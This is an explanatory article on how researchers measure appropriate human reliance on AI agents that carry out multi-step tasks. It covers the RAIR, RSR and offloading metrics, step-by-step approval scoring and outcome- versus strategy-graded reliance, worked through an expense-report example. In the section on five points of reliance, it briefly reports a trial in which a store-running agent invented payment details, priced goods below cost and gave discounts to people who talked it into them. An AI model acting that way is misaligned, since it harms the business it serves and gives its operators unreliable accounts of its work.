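# Measuring Appropriate Reliance When Users Delegate Multi-Step Tasks to AI Agents

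## Reliance on advice and reliance on an agent that does the whole job

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, using tools such as a web browser, files or program code. People give agents whole tasks with several dependent steps, such as booking a trip or preparing a report from scattered records. Users rely on an agent appropriately when how much work they hand over, and how much of it they check, fit the agent's reliability and the stakes. Users who rely too much let errors through, while those who rely too little redo or supervise work that the agent would have done well. Most methods for measuring appropriate reliance come from an older and simpler setting, in which a system offers one recommendation and a person accepts or rejects it.

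Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, treat handing over an entire task as different from taking advice, because the agent may also plan and carry out the work. They asked 289 US adults about 45 possible uses of agents, from travel booking to diagnostic suggestions. In written answers, respondents often wanted the agent to do much of the work while they kept some involvement, oversight or the final say. These are stated preferences about imagined scenarios, and people may behave differently with a working agent.

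### Trust and reliance

Trust is what the user believes or feels about the agent, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the user does, such as handing over the task, approving a step, not intervening, or using the result. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In their model, beliefs about a machine's abilities shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to rely, and the intention becomes behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as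 Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports results from the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for developers. Of nearly 50,000 respondents, 84% used AI tools or planned to, while 33% said they trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code. If the same people answered both questions, at least half used or planned to use AI tools without saying they trusted the accuracy of the code. Using a tool is a weak form of reliance, though, because a programmer can generate code every day and still test every line.

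The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) showed a sharper split between trust and reliance. In think-aloud sessions and interviews, they criticised AI answers for invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still relied on them heavily. They had high trust in human experts but relied on them little, which the paper attributes partly to social barriers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust questionnaire correlated moderately with following the AI's recommendations (r = 0.425). The scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how far participants followed the advice (R² = 0.181), so the questionnaire alone would predict behaviour poorly.

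*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured both how accurate students thought an assistant was and whether they followed its advice. Undergraduates answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an assistant built on the language model GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the correct answer with one group and always for the wrong answer with another. Nobody told the students which answers were correct. In the fifth conversation the assistant always disagreed with the student, and students switched to its answer 90% of the time if it had been right before and 89% of the time if it had been wrong. Afterwards they rated how often the assistant had said incorrect things, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average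 was 3.0 for the assistant that had been right and 4.0 for the one that had been wrong, so the students noticed some difference in accuracy but were about equally likely to follow either assistant.

That result needs some care because the fifth question was one on which each student felt least sure, which made switching easy. When Jones and colleagues repeated the test with questions that students had answered correctly and with great confidence, far fewer switched, but the assistant's record still had no detectable effect (38% switched after a good record and 48% after a bad one). The ratings were less stable than the switching result. In the first test, students also said how likely they would be to follow the advisor in real life, which is closer to what most people mean by trust, and the difference between the groups (4.5 against 3.9) could have been chance. In the repeat, the two groups'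 ratings of incorrectness no longer differed reliably either.

Records of behaviour show what users do but, unlike questionnaires, reveal little about what they think. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which examines real conversations with language models, notes that transcripts show what users say next but not, for the most part, their private beliefs or later decisions. A researcher who sees in a log that someone approved an agent's action cannot tell whether the person was confident or in a hurry.

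### Misuse, disuse and the advice experiment

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named two kinds of inappropriate reliance on automation in general. They used "misuse" for over-reliance, which leads people to monitor a machine badly or make biased decisions, and "disuse" for neglecting or underusing it. They traced much disuse to false alarms. They used a third term, "abuse", for when designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects the people who work with it.

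Lee and See illustrated misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. They illustrated disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost the benefits of automation. They explained such failures partly by calibration, which is how well trust matches what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. They also considered the specificity of trust, meaning whether a person trusts each function separately or the machine as a whole. Specificity matters more for an agent than for a single-purpose device, because one agent may be excellent at finding documents and poor at applying a company's rules to them. Well-calibrated trust still does not guarantee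 appropriate reliance, because time, effort and necessity also affect whether people rely on a machine.

To study reliance directly, AI researchers borrowed an experiment from psychology called the judge-advisor framework, which psychologists had used to study how people take advice from other people. Suppose the task is to decide whether an expense claim breaks a company's rules. The participant reads the claim and answers that it does not. The AI system then advises that it does. The participant answers again, keeping or changing the first answer. The researcher, who knows the correct answer, repeats this over many claims and compares the participant's answers with the advice and the truth. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour, and in 20 of them participants answered both before and after the advice.

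The usual definitions follow from this set-up. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024), in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research synthesis from Microsoft, arrange the possibilities in a grid much like this one:

| | User accepts the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance on the AI | Under-reliance |
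| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

The grid leaves one common case in dispute, in which a participant answers wrongly, sees the AI give the same wrong answer, and keeps it. According to Raees and Papangelis, the traditional scoring method counts this as over-reliance, while a newer method excludes it because the advice changed nothing. The grid also scores every decision by its outcome, so a person who accepts advice from a system that is almost never wrong is counted as over-relying when the system does make a mistake. The alternative is to judge the decision by what the user could expect when making it.

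*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines over-reliance more broadly, to also include delegating to a system when delegation is undesirable. This definition covers the decision to delegate, which users make before there is any output to accept or reject.

### Five points at which a user relies on an agent

An employee has come back from a work trip and owes her company an expense report. Her receipts are in her mailbox and among the photographs on her phone, and her payments are on a card statement. She gives the job to an agent, which does it in 20 steps:

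| Steps | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | Finds the trip dates in her calendar, searches her mailbox, logs in to her card account (step 3), downloads the statement and reads the photographed receipts |
| 6–12 | Matches receipts to card payments, e-mails the hotel for a missing invoice (step 8) and converts foreign amounts (step 10) |
| 13–17 | Separates private spending, sorts the rest into the company's categories and compares it with the spending limits |
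| 18–20 | Fills in the form, attaches the receipts and saves a finished draft in the company's expense system |

The employee relies on the agent at five points.

1. Handing over the task. She decides to give the report to the agent at all, and with it access to her mailbox and card account. She could have written the report herself, or asked the agent only to collect the receipts.
2. Approving the plan. Before it acts, the agent shows her the 20 steps and she lets it go ahead. If the plan had no step for separating private spending, no amount of careful work afterwards would put that right.
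3. Approving single actions. The agent stops before logging in to the card account and again before writing to the hotel, and waits for her permission each time.
4. Leaving the agent to run. During the other 18 steps she could watch, and could stop the agent or correct it. She answers other e-mail instead.
5. Using the result. She signs the draft and submits it under her own name.

Using an agent's finished result is most like taking advice, because the user either accepts the output or doesn't. Leaving the agent to run is least like it. The user then relies on the agent by doing nothing, as the crew of the Royal Majesty did, and the agent can do a lot between approvals. Wheeler and colleagues cite a trial in which an agent ran a small store for a month. It invented payment details, priced goods below cost and gave unwarranted discounts to people who talked it into them. They also cite a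 study of 248 people who used an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying online. The quality of the agent's plan and the user's involvement in carrying it out both affected how well trust was calibrated and how well the user and agent performed together, which is a reason to observe planning and execution separately.

How much checking is sensible at one point depends on what the employee does at the others. If she plans to compare every line of the draft with its receipt before signing, she can reasonably ignore the agent while it works. If she plans to sign without reading the draft, the plan and the two permission requests are her only remaining chances to check the work. A researcher who recorded only the 18 unwatched steps would see the same behaviour in both cases and could not tell whether either was over-reliance.

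### What the advice experiment supplies and delegation lacks

In the advice experiment, the researcher has the user's own first answer. Without it, the researcher could not distinguish a person whom the AI persuaded from one who already agreed with it. The employee never writes her own report, because she used the agent to avoid that work. A researcher could make her write one first, but she would then know her receipts far better than a normal user does, and would probably catch errors that a normal user would miss. Even with a first draft, the AI's influence would be hard to trace in longer exchanges. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that people refine their requests to a language model over many turns while its output shapes their framing and wording, which makes it hard to separate the user's contribution from the model's.

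Studies of advice also have a single unit to count: a question, a piece of advice, a decision. The expense report could count as one decision, 20 steps, five points of reliance or as many units as the form has lines, and the choice changes the result. If the agent uses the wrong exchange rate at step 10, the foreign amounts and the total will be wrong, and the comparison with the spending limits may be too. A researcher then has to decide whether the employee who signs the form has missed one error or several. The employee may also correct two lines and accept the rest, in which case she neither accepts nor rejects the report as a whole. Passi and colleagues note that most research on appropriate reliance assumes an output is either fully right or fully wrong, and they doubt that this holds for systems that generate text.

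The experiment's questions have known correct answers because the researcher chose them. Parts of the expense report can also be checked for correctness, such as whether the form shows the sum the hotel charged. But two accountants might disagree about whether dinner with a client who is also an old friend is a business or private expense. Where no standard of correctness exists, Ibrahim and colleagues would judge reliance by outcomes, such as whether the user achieved the goal, and they accept that some outcomes take days or weeks to appear. Prompt payment would not show that the employee's report was correct, since a finance department can pay a wrong claim without noticing, and an auditor may review it a year later or never.

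## Agreement and switch rates, from single recommendations to plans and steps

Researchers usually summarise an advice experiment in a few rates. The simplest is the agreement fraction, the share of all decisions in which the user's final answer matches the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changed to the AI's answer. A researcher can calculate both without knowing which answers were correct.

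Two other rates do require the correct answers. Schemmer and colleagues proposed them in 2023, and Casolin, Salim and Newell set out the formulas in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024). Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the rate at which users switched when they began with a wrong answer and the AI gave the right one. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the rate at which users kept their answer when they began right and the AI was wrong. A low RAIR points to under-reliance and a low RSR to over-reliance.

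Suppose the participant in the expense-claim experiment judges 100 claims. Each claim has only two possible answers, so whenever she and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right.

| First answers | Claims | What the participant does after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | Keeps her answer |
| Both wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer |
| Only the AI right | 25 | Switches in 15, keeps her answer in 10 |
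| Only the participant right | 15 | Switches in 3, keeps her answer in 12 |

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers matching the AI's ÷ all decisions | (60 + 18) ÷ 100 = 78% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 18 ÷ 40 = 45% |
| RAIR | Switches when only the AI is right ÷ cases when only the AI is right | 15 ÷ 25 = 0.60 |
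| RSR | Answers kept when only the user is right ÷ cases when only the user is right | 12 ÷ 15 = 0.80 |

The participant would have matched the AI on 60 claims without seeing its answers, and those claims make up most of the 78% agreement. The switch fraction leaves them out, but neither rate accounts for who was right. A second participant could switch in only 3 of the 25 cases where the AI alone was right and in all 15 where it was wrong, and he would have the same agreement and switch fractions as the first participant. But his RAIR would be 0.12 and his RSR 0, and he would finish with 53 correct answers to her 77.

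RAIR and RSR distinguish these two people, but they leave out the 60 claims on which the participant and the AI agreed from the start. If both had been wrong on 30 of those claims instead of 10, all four measures would stay the same, but her correct answers would fall from 77 to 57 and the AI's accuracy from 75% to 55%. None of the four measures includes the stakes, the time she spent, or whether she had any way to tell that a piece of advice was wrong.

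He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, used all four measures in an experiment with 249 people on logical reasoning questions. Participants who overestimated their own performance relied less on the AI than the others. The paper also reports accuracy with initial disagreement, the share of disagreements that end in a correct final answer. In the expense example, that is 27 of 40, or 67.5%.

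RSR is often calculated from very few decisions. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 people judged ten factual claims with help from an AI that was wrong on three of them. Each person's RSR therefore depended on at most three decisions, and on fewer if their initial answer to any of those three claims was wrong. Average RSR in the four experimental groups ranged from 0.46 to 0.73, with standard deviations between 0.43 and 0.48. The largest possible standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1 is about 0.5, so many participants must have scored at or near 0 or 1. Researchers have even fewer cases to measure when an agent seldom makes mistakes.

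Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, combine RAIR and RSR into a single number by dividing the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. The expense example gives 0.60 ÷ 0.20 = 3, and a result of 1 would mean the participant followed the AI equally often whether it was right or wrong. They used this ratio to compare three ways of presenting a language model's advice to 400 people. On law-school reasoning questions, highlighting uncertain words and giving an argument without stating the answer each made people better at resisting wrong advice. Both also seemed to make people follow right advice less, though that drop could have been chance, and neither raised the ratio significantly.

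A single overall score can hide this kind of trade-off. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. The overall score can rise simply because people more often follow an AI that is usually right. Separating how much people rely on the AI from how well they tell right advice from wrong requires a different calculation, which belongs with the scoring of delegation decisions.

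### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis found that the 22 studies they reviewed did not share a definition of appropriate reliance. Ten compared the user's final answer with the AI's advice and the correct answer, which the review calls the traditional view. Another ten took the appropriateness view, which uses RAIR and RSR. The remaining two took the dominance view, developed by Cabitza and colleagues, and assessed whether the technology's influence on the user was beneficial or harmful.

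The choice of view greatly changes the measured rates of over-reliance and under-reliance. In the expense example, the AI was wrong on 25 claims. The participant started with the same wrong answer on 10 of them and switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one on 3. On the traditional view, she over-relied in all 13 cases, or 52% of the 25. On the appropriateness view, only the 15 claims she started by getting right are relevant, and she switched on 3 of them, or 20%. The over-reliance formula in the review's own appendix divides the same 3 by all 40 disagreements, which gives 7.5%. Under-reliance is higher on the appropriateness view. She rejected 10 of the AI's 75 right answers (13%), but those 10 are 40% of the cases in which the AI could have corrected her. Two studies may therefore report different rates of "over-reliance" only because they use different denominators.

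Studies that take the dominance view use odds ratios. In Casolin and colleagues' formulas, the ratio for automation bias divides the odds that a user drops a right answer for wrong advice by the odds that the user keeps the right answer. For the participant with the expense claims, this ratio is (3 ÷ 97) ÷ (12 ÷ 88), or about 0.23. A second ratio, for algorithm aversion, divides the odds of a harmful refusal of right advice by the odds of a helpful switch to it. This ratio is (10 ÷ 90) ÷ (15 ÷ 85), or about 0.63. Both ratios are below 1, so the helpful choice was more common than the harmful one in each kind of disagreement.

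Eight of the 22 studies reported the agreement fraction, and eight reported the switch fraction. Raees and Papangelis do not accept either as a measure of appropriate reliance, and they excluded studies that reported no other measure. Sixteen studies reported plain accuracy. Twenty of the 22 used novice participants, and about a third simulated the AI. All three views also assume that the person makes the final decision and carries it out. That assumption fails for an agent, which may have sent an e-mail or paid a bill before the user decides anything.

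### Comparing plans before and after the agent's proposal

An agent's plan is a proposal, so a researcher can copy the advice experiment quite closely by asking the user to plan first. Before the employee with the expense report sees the agent's 20 steps, she writes down how she would do the job. The agent then shows its plan, she accepts or edits it, and the researcher compares her first plan, the agent's plan, and the final version.

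The researcher first has to decide what counts as one disagreement. Suppose a sound plan must meet ten requirements, such as finding every receipt and separating private spending. The employee's plan and the agent's both meet six of them and differ on the other four. The employee forgot to chase the missing hotel invoice, convert the foreign amounts and check the spending limits, all of which the agent's plan includes. Her plan separates private spending, which the agent's does not. She accepts the agent's plan unchanged.

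Counted by requirement, she switched to the agent's answer in all four disagreements. Her RAIR is 3 ÷ 3 = 1.00 and her RSR is 0 ÷ 1 = 0. If the unit is the whole plan, both plans were wrong, so RAIR and RSR exclude the case, and it counts as over-reliance under the traditional view. For tasks with degrees of error, Bo and colleagues count a move to a less wrong answer as correct reliance on the AI. By that rule, she was right to accept the agent's plan, because it met nine requirements and hers met seven, although the report will still charge the company for her private spending.

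Overriding a bad plan does not guarantee a better one either. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) accounted for this in a task where participants chose among one best target, two middling ones and one worst. It counted rejecting a poor suggestion as appropriate reliance only if the participant's replacement was better. The same rule would work for edited plans if someone can judge which of two plans is better.

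Users may also accept part of a plan. Bo and colleagues measured partial acceptance of advice in a task where people estimated the number of beans in a jar. Their measure, weight of advice, is the distance the user moved from their first estimate divided by the distance between that estimate and the advice. Someone who guesses 400, sees advice of 600 and settles on 500 has a weight of advice of 0.5. People relied on the advice in 79.7% of trials if any movement towards it counted as reliance, 60.7% if they had to move more than halfway, and 32.7% if they had to adopt it almost completely. Researchers face a similar choice of threshold when they classify a user who kept 14 of an agent's 20 steps, and should report results at several thresholds.

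An agent's plan can influence a user's decision even if the user adopts none of it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians sometimes moved towards or away from treatments close to the one the AI had named. One version of the AI listed plans to avoid. When it wrongly ruled out a good plan, the share of participants choosing the plans it mentioned fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Such shifts would not show up in a count of how often people adopt the AI's recommendation.

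A first plan also rarely includes everything a person would do. The employee might have noticed the missing invoice when she reached the hotel payment. Her first plan would then make her look more dependent on the agent's plan than she was.

### Scoring approval step by step

A researcher can instead have the agent stop at each of its 20 steps and record whether the employee approves, which doesn't require the employee to make her own plan. If the agent's only mistake is using the wrong exchange rate at step 10 and the employee approves every step, the agreement fraction is 100% and 95% of her approvals are correct, but the report is wrong. The researcher cannot calculate the switch fraction, RAIR or RSR, because the employee gave no answer of her own before each step. Approval logs from real products also lack these prior answers.

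Suppose a more suspicious colleague does the same job. He rejects step 10, but also rejects three steps that were fine, so he makes the right decision on 17 of 20 steps, or 85%. After some needless extra work, he submits a correct report, yet his step score is lower than that of the employee who accepted the fatal error.

High scores on single steps also do not guarantee good judgement across a whole task. If a user judged each step correctly 95% of the time, and her mistakes were independent, she would judge all 20 steps correctly in only about 36% of reports (0.95^20). Many of her mistakes would be harmless, so this is not the rate of correct reports.

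In practice, the steps depend on one another, and the wrong exchange rate also spoils the comparison with the spending limits (step 17) and the form (step 18). A researcher who judges each step by its output counts three errors, and the employee's score falls to 85%. If the researcher instead judges whether each step was right given its input, there is one error and the score stays at 95%. The second method suits a study of whether users notice mistakes, since someone who missed the exchange rate had little chance of finding anything wrong at step 17. The dependence between steps also means that 30 people approving 20 steps each do not supply 600 independent observations. The analysis has to group the steps by person and by task, or the results will seem more certain than they are.

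Weighting the steps by their consequences corrects the ranking of the two colleagues. If step 10 weighs as much as the other 19 combined, approving everything scores 50% and the suspicious colleague scores 92%. The researcher should fix the weights before seeing where the agent went wrong, because almost any step looks critical once it has failed. It also makes sense to give each step two weights, because approving a bad step and rejecting a good one do different amounts of harm. If the employee approves a bad e-mail to the hotel, she cannot unsend it, but she can still correct a wrong exchange rate before she signs. Rejecting either of them when it was fine wastes a few minutes.

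*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* provides some evidence on how judgements of steps relate to reliance on the final result. Its AI split each factual claim into three smaller ones, checked those against documents and then gave a verdict on the whole claim. Participants in two of the four groups judged the smaller claims themselves before they saw the AI's answers, and were right 73% of the time. Their accuracy on the smaller claims correlated with giving more correct final answers (0.477) and with accepting right advice, as measured by RAIR (0.270). It had no reliable correlation with resisting wrong advice, as measured by RSR (0.089), but RSR was so noisy in this study that this is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated.

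The paper calls accuracy on the smaller claims "appropriate reliance at intermediate steps". But participants gave those answers before seeing the AI's, so the figure is better read as a measure of their own skill. To measure reliance on each step, a researcher would have to show participants the AI's answer to that step and see whether they kept or changed their first answer.

### Measuring the workflow as a whole

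*Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measures reliance over an entire workflow and does not need a first answer from the user. Software records the user's keystrokes, clicks and screenshots and turns them into a list of *n* steps. A language model then replaces every step that involved AI with the steps an average person would have needed without it, which gives a longer list of *m* steps. The offloading score is (*m* − *n*) ÷ *m*, the fraction of steps the AI saved. If the employee spent 5 steps instructing the agent, approving its requests and signing the form, and would have needed 25 on her own, her score is 0.80.

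In a test of the measure, 40 freelance developers built small web applications with whatever AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools when they are short of time, so a valid measure should give the one-hour group a higher score. That group scored 0.451, compared with 0.308 for the four-hour group (p = 0.018). The fraction of the final code that came from the AI also differed, at 0.152 against 0.052, but that difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.072). Developers' ratings of their own mental workload were almost the same in both groups. Human judges found more than 85% of a sample of the simulated steps at least plausible.

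The employee's offloading score would be 0.80 whether her report was right or wrong. The score measures how much someone relies on AI, so a researcher also needs an outcome to judge whether that was too much. Padmakumar and colleagues used how well the developers could answer questions about their own code. Across all participants, higher offloading went with slightly worse understanding (a correlation of −0.145). The correlation strengthened to −0.440 when they excluded a cluster of about 30% of participants, who had relied heavily on AI and still understood their code. Several of these participants said they had used the tool for features they did not know how to build. That is a reasonable explanation, but removing a group because it departs from the trend will always strengthen the trend, so the second figure deserves less weight.

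### How asking for a first answer changes behaviour

Calculating the switch fraction, RAIR or RSR requires the user's own answer, and asking for it changes how people treat the AI. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared two ways of giving AI assistance in radiology. Participants who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to agree with the AI than those who saw its answer at the start, whether or not the AI was right. They also rated its advice as less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to seek a colleague's opinion. They did not take longer to complete the task.

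The amount of work people do before seeing the AI's final verdict also seems to matter. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, two groups saw the same information alongside that verdict, but one had already judged each claim as a whole and the other had worked through its three parts. The agreement fraction was 0.83 in the first group and 0.75 in the second. RSR was 0.47 in the first and 0.65 in the second, so working through the parts helped people keep right answers. Final accuracy was almost identical, at 67% and 66%.

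Bo and colleagues defend asking participants for their own answer before showing them the advice. They wanted to imitate someone who has already tried a problem before turning to a chatbot, and they argue that paid participants who see the advice along with the question have little reason to think for themselves, which can artificially inflate over-reliance. This argument is good for studies of advice but weaker for delegation, where users have usually not attempted the work. A delegation study that asks users for their own plan first will probably understate over-reliance.

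One way round this is to ask only a random half of the participants for a plan. The difference in how often the two halves accept the agent's plan shows how much being asked changed behaviour, and the plans from the half who were asked show roughly what people would have done alone. However, the researcher cannot tell which individuals in the other half changed their minds.

### Trust in the plan and trust in its execution

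*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), the 248-person study that Wheeler and colleagues cite, examined plans and execution separately. Each participant did six everyday tasks with an agent in a simulated environment: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent wrote a plan and then turned each step into an action. Its plans were flawed for the first three tasks and sound for the other three.

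The experiment had a two-by-two design. Half the participants could edit the agent's plan, and the rest had to accept it unchanged. Within each half, some could approve, correct or replace every action as the agent worked, while the others could only accept the results. Each of the four groups had 60 to 64 people.

For every task, participants answered yes or no to whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted the execution. Experts rated each plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that it covered every requirement with all the necessary details. He and colleagues then calculated what they call calibrated trust. If *I*( ) stands for 1 when everything in the brackets is true and for 0 otherwise, the formulas are:

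- Calibrated trust in the plan = *I*(trust = yes, plan quality = 5) + *I*(trust = no, plan quality < 5)
- Calibrated trust in the execution = *I*(trust = yes, result correct) + *I*(trust = no, result wrong)

Each task is scored 1 or 0, and a participant's result is the average over six tasks. The means were 0.50 for plans and 0.64 for execution. These scores measure trust, not reliance, because a participant who distrusted a plan but could not edit it still had to go ahead with it.

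Someone who trusted every plan would have scored about 0.50, so a mean of 0.50 is not evidence that people judged half the plans well. In the groups that could not edit, half the plans were flawed, so trusting every plan would have scored exactly 0.50. Across all four groups, 717 of the 1,488 final plans received the top rating, so blind trust would have scored 0.48 and blind distrust 0.52. In the single-task results, most people did trust nearly everything.

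| Task | Agent's original plan | Calibrated trust in the plan, lowest and highest of four groups | Correct results when the user could change nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0.11 to 0.27 | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 0.11 to 0.21 | 78% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 0.03 to 0.10 | 44% |
| Alarms | Sound | 0.80 to 0.97 | 95% |
| Flights | Sound | 0.82 to 0.90 | 98% |
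| Trip to Japan | Sound | 0.75 to 0.85 | 6% |

Scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.27 on the tasks with flawed plans and from 0.75 to 0.97 on those with sound plans. He and colleagues suggest that the flawed plans were convincing because they were clearly laid out and covered most of what the task required. This may well be right, but the three tasks with flawed plans were also the three that pilot participants had rated as riskier, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the plan from that of the task.

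The last column shows a problem with the measure. Participants judged whether carrying out the plan could give a correct outcome, but their score depended on the plan's quality. The credit card plan was flawed, so participants who trusted it scored 0, even though the agent completed the payment correctly 78% of the time when left alone. The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, so participants who trusted it scored 1, even though the agent tended to pick an unsuitable itinerary and succeeded only 6% of the time.

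People judged executions somewhat more accurately than plans. Across the study, 52% of executions were correct, so trusting every execution would have scored 0.52, and the actual mean was 0.64. The difference was clearest in the currency task, where the plan put two transactions into one step and the agent therefore carried out only one of them. Among participants who could change nothing, 11% distrusted the plan and 48% distrusted the execution. The flaw was apparently easier to see once the agent had acted on it, which is a reason to worry about relying on plan approval to prevent irreversible actions.

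Letting people take part in planning or execution did not improve calibrated trust. Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Their edits improved the plan for the currency task but made sound plans worse, and average plan quality fell slightly, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7. On the Japan trip task, taking part in execution raised correct results from 6% to 23% among people with unedited plans. Across all six tasks, the differences in correct results between groups could have been due to chance.

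The study also scored the agent's actions on whether they exactly matched a reference sequence and on whether the result was correct. On the television repair, in the group that could change actions but not the plan, 12% of sequences matched the reference, while 42% gave a correct result. Some of the difference came from harmless extra actions, such as an unnecessary search. Step scores can therefore make a successful task look like a failure, just as they can make the employee's failed report look 95% correct.

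The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early language model, so its error rates don't indicate how often current agents fail. The problem with the average score gets worse as agents improve. If 95 of 100 plans are sound, a user who trusts them all scores 0.95. A user who rejects all five flawed plans, along with ten sound ones, scores 0.90, although only this second user noticed anything wrong. Scoring flawed and sound plans separately would show the difference. The first user would score 0 on flawed plans and 1.00 on sound ones, while the second would score 1.00 and 0.89.

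## When handing over a task, and checking it, is the right decision

RAIR, RSR and most other measures of over-reliance depend on whether the AI turned out to be right, which users often learn only afterwards, if at all. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance. Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which a person should accept a recommendation if, given what they knew at the time, the AI was likely to do better than they would, and reject it otherwise.

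### Judging the outcome or the decision

Grading reliance by outcome makes the score depend partly on luck. Fok and Weld ask whether a patient who saw the best doctor in the world but had an unlucky result acted inappropriately. They also imagine two loan applications with identical details. The AI predicts that neither borrower will default, but one does. Under outcome grading, a loan officer who followed both predictions relied appropriately in one case and over-relied in the other, even though she could not have told the applications apart.

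Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that counting outcomes can also suggest the wrong remedy. When people with an AI's help do worse than the AI alone, they apparently should have followed it more. But most of their errors may come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests they should follow it less. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 claims. A user accepts 86 of its right answers and rejects the other 4, and she accepts 9 of its wrong answers and corrects the remaining one. She gets 87 claims right, when following the AI every time would have given her 90, yet 9 of her 13 errors are over-reliance and 4 are under-reliance.

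Outcome grading is simpler in that a researcher needs only the correct answers. Strategy grading requires estimates of how well the AI and the user would each have done, and those estimates may be wrong. Outcomes are also good evidence about a decision when the user could have checked easily. Fok and Weld describe an AI that reports whether a maze has a way through and highlights the path. Anyone can trace the path in seconds, so a user who accepts one that runs through a wall has clearly decided badly. A user can't check an expense report with 40 receipts as quickly or conclusively.

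Outcome grading and strategy grading can produce opposite verdicts. The employee from the earlier example gives the agent a kind of report that it gets right 80% of the time, and she checks the draft against her receipts. Her checks catch four in five wrong reports, but this time she misses a wrong hotel charge. A colleague back from a five-country trip knows that the agent gets such reports right only half the time, but he signs the draft without reading it, and it happens to be correct. Under outcome grading, she over-relied and he relied appropriately. Strategy grading reverses both verdicts, because her chance of submitting a wrong report was 4% (0.2 × 0.2) and his was 50%.

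A longer record would expose the colleague, who could expect five wrong reports in ten such trips. Outcomes are therefore better evidence about a habit than about a single decision. They are weaker evidence when an agent seldom fails or when each task is different, and both are common in delegation. Strategy grading is the better standard for judging a user's decisions, though researchers still need outcomes to measure the agent's reliability.

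Neither outcome grading nor strategy grading measures how well people do the work. Fok and Weld imagine Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories and are right 80% and 50% of the time on their own. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them recognise exactly when it is right. Each accepts the AI's correct answers and otherwise works alone. Avery reaches 82% accuracy (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) and Blake 55%, yet both have almost perfect outcome-graded reliance. Strategy grading would also rate them equally, since both follow the best policy available to them.

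Anyone who grades strategies must also decide what information the user's expectation should rest on. It could rest on the AI's past record alone, or also on the details of the case. Experienced photographers, for example, override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it often fails there. The expectation could also take into account what the AI recommended. Someone who knows that an AI rarely raises a false alarm can accept its positive results and check only the negative ones. With an agent, the user gets this information in stages. The employee knows how many currencies her trip involved when she hands over the report, but she sees the draft only when she decides whether to sign. A researcher should judge each decision by what the user knew when she made it.

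### A rule for three options

Fok and Weld compare only who is more likely to be right, which leaves out the stakes and the user's time. Guo and colleagues include the stakes. They define appropriate reliance as the reliance of a rational decision-maker who uses the available information to get the highest expected payoff. But the person in their framework only chooses between two answers, the human's and the AI's. A user who delegates can do the task alone, hand it over and check the result, or hand it over unchecked. Six quantities are enough to compare these options:

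- *p* is task reliability, the probability that the agent completes this kind of task acceptably.
- *V* is the value of a right result.
- *L* is the loss from a wrong result that the user does not notice.
- *H* is the cost of doing the task oneself, on the assumption that the user always gets it right.
- *C* is the cost of checking.
- *d* is the share of the agent's failures that a check catches.

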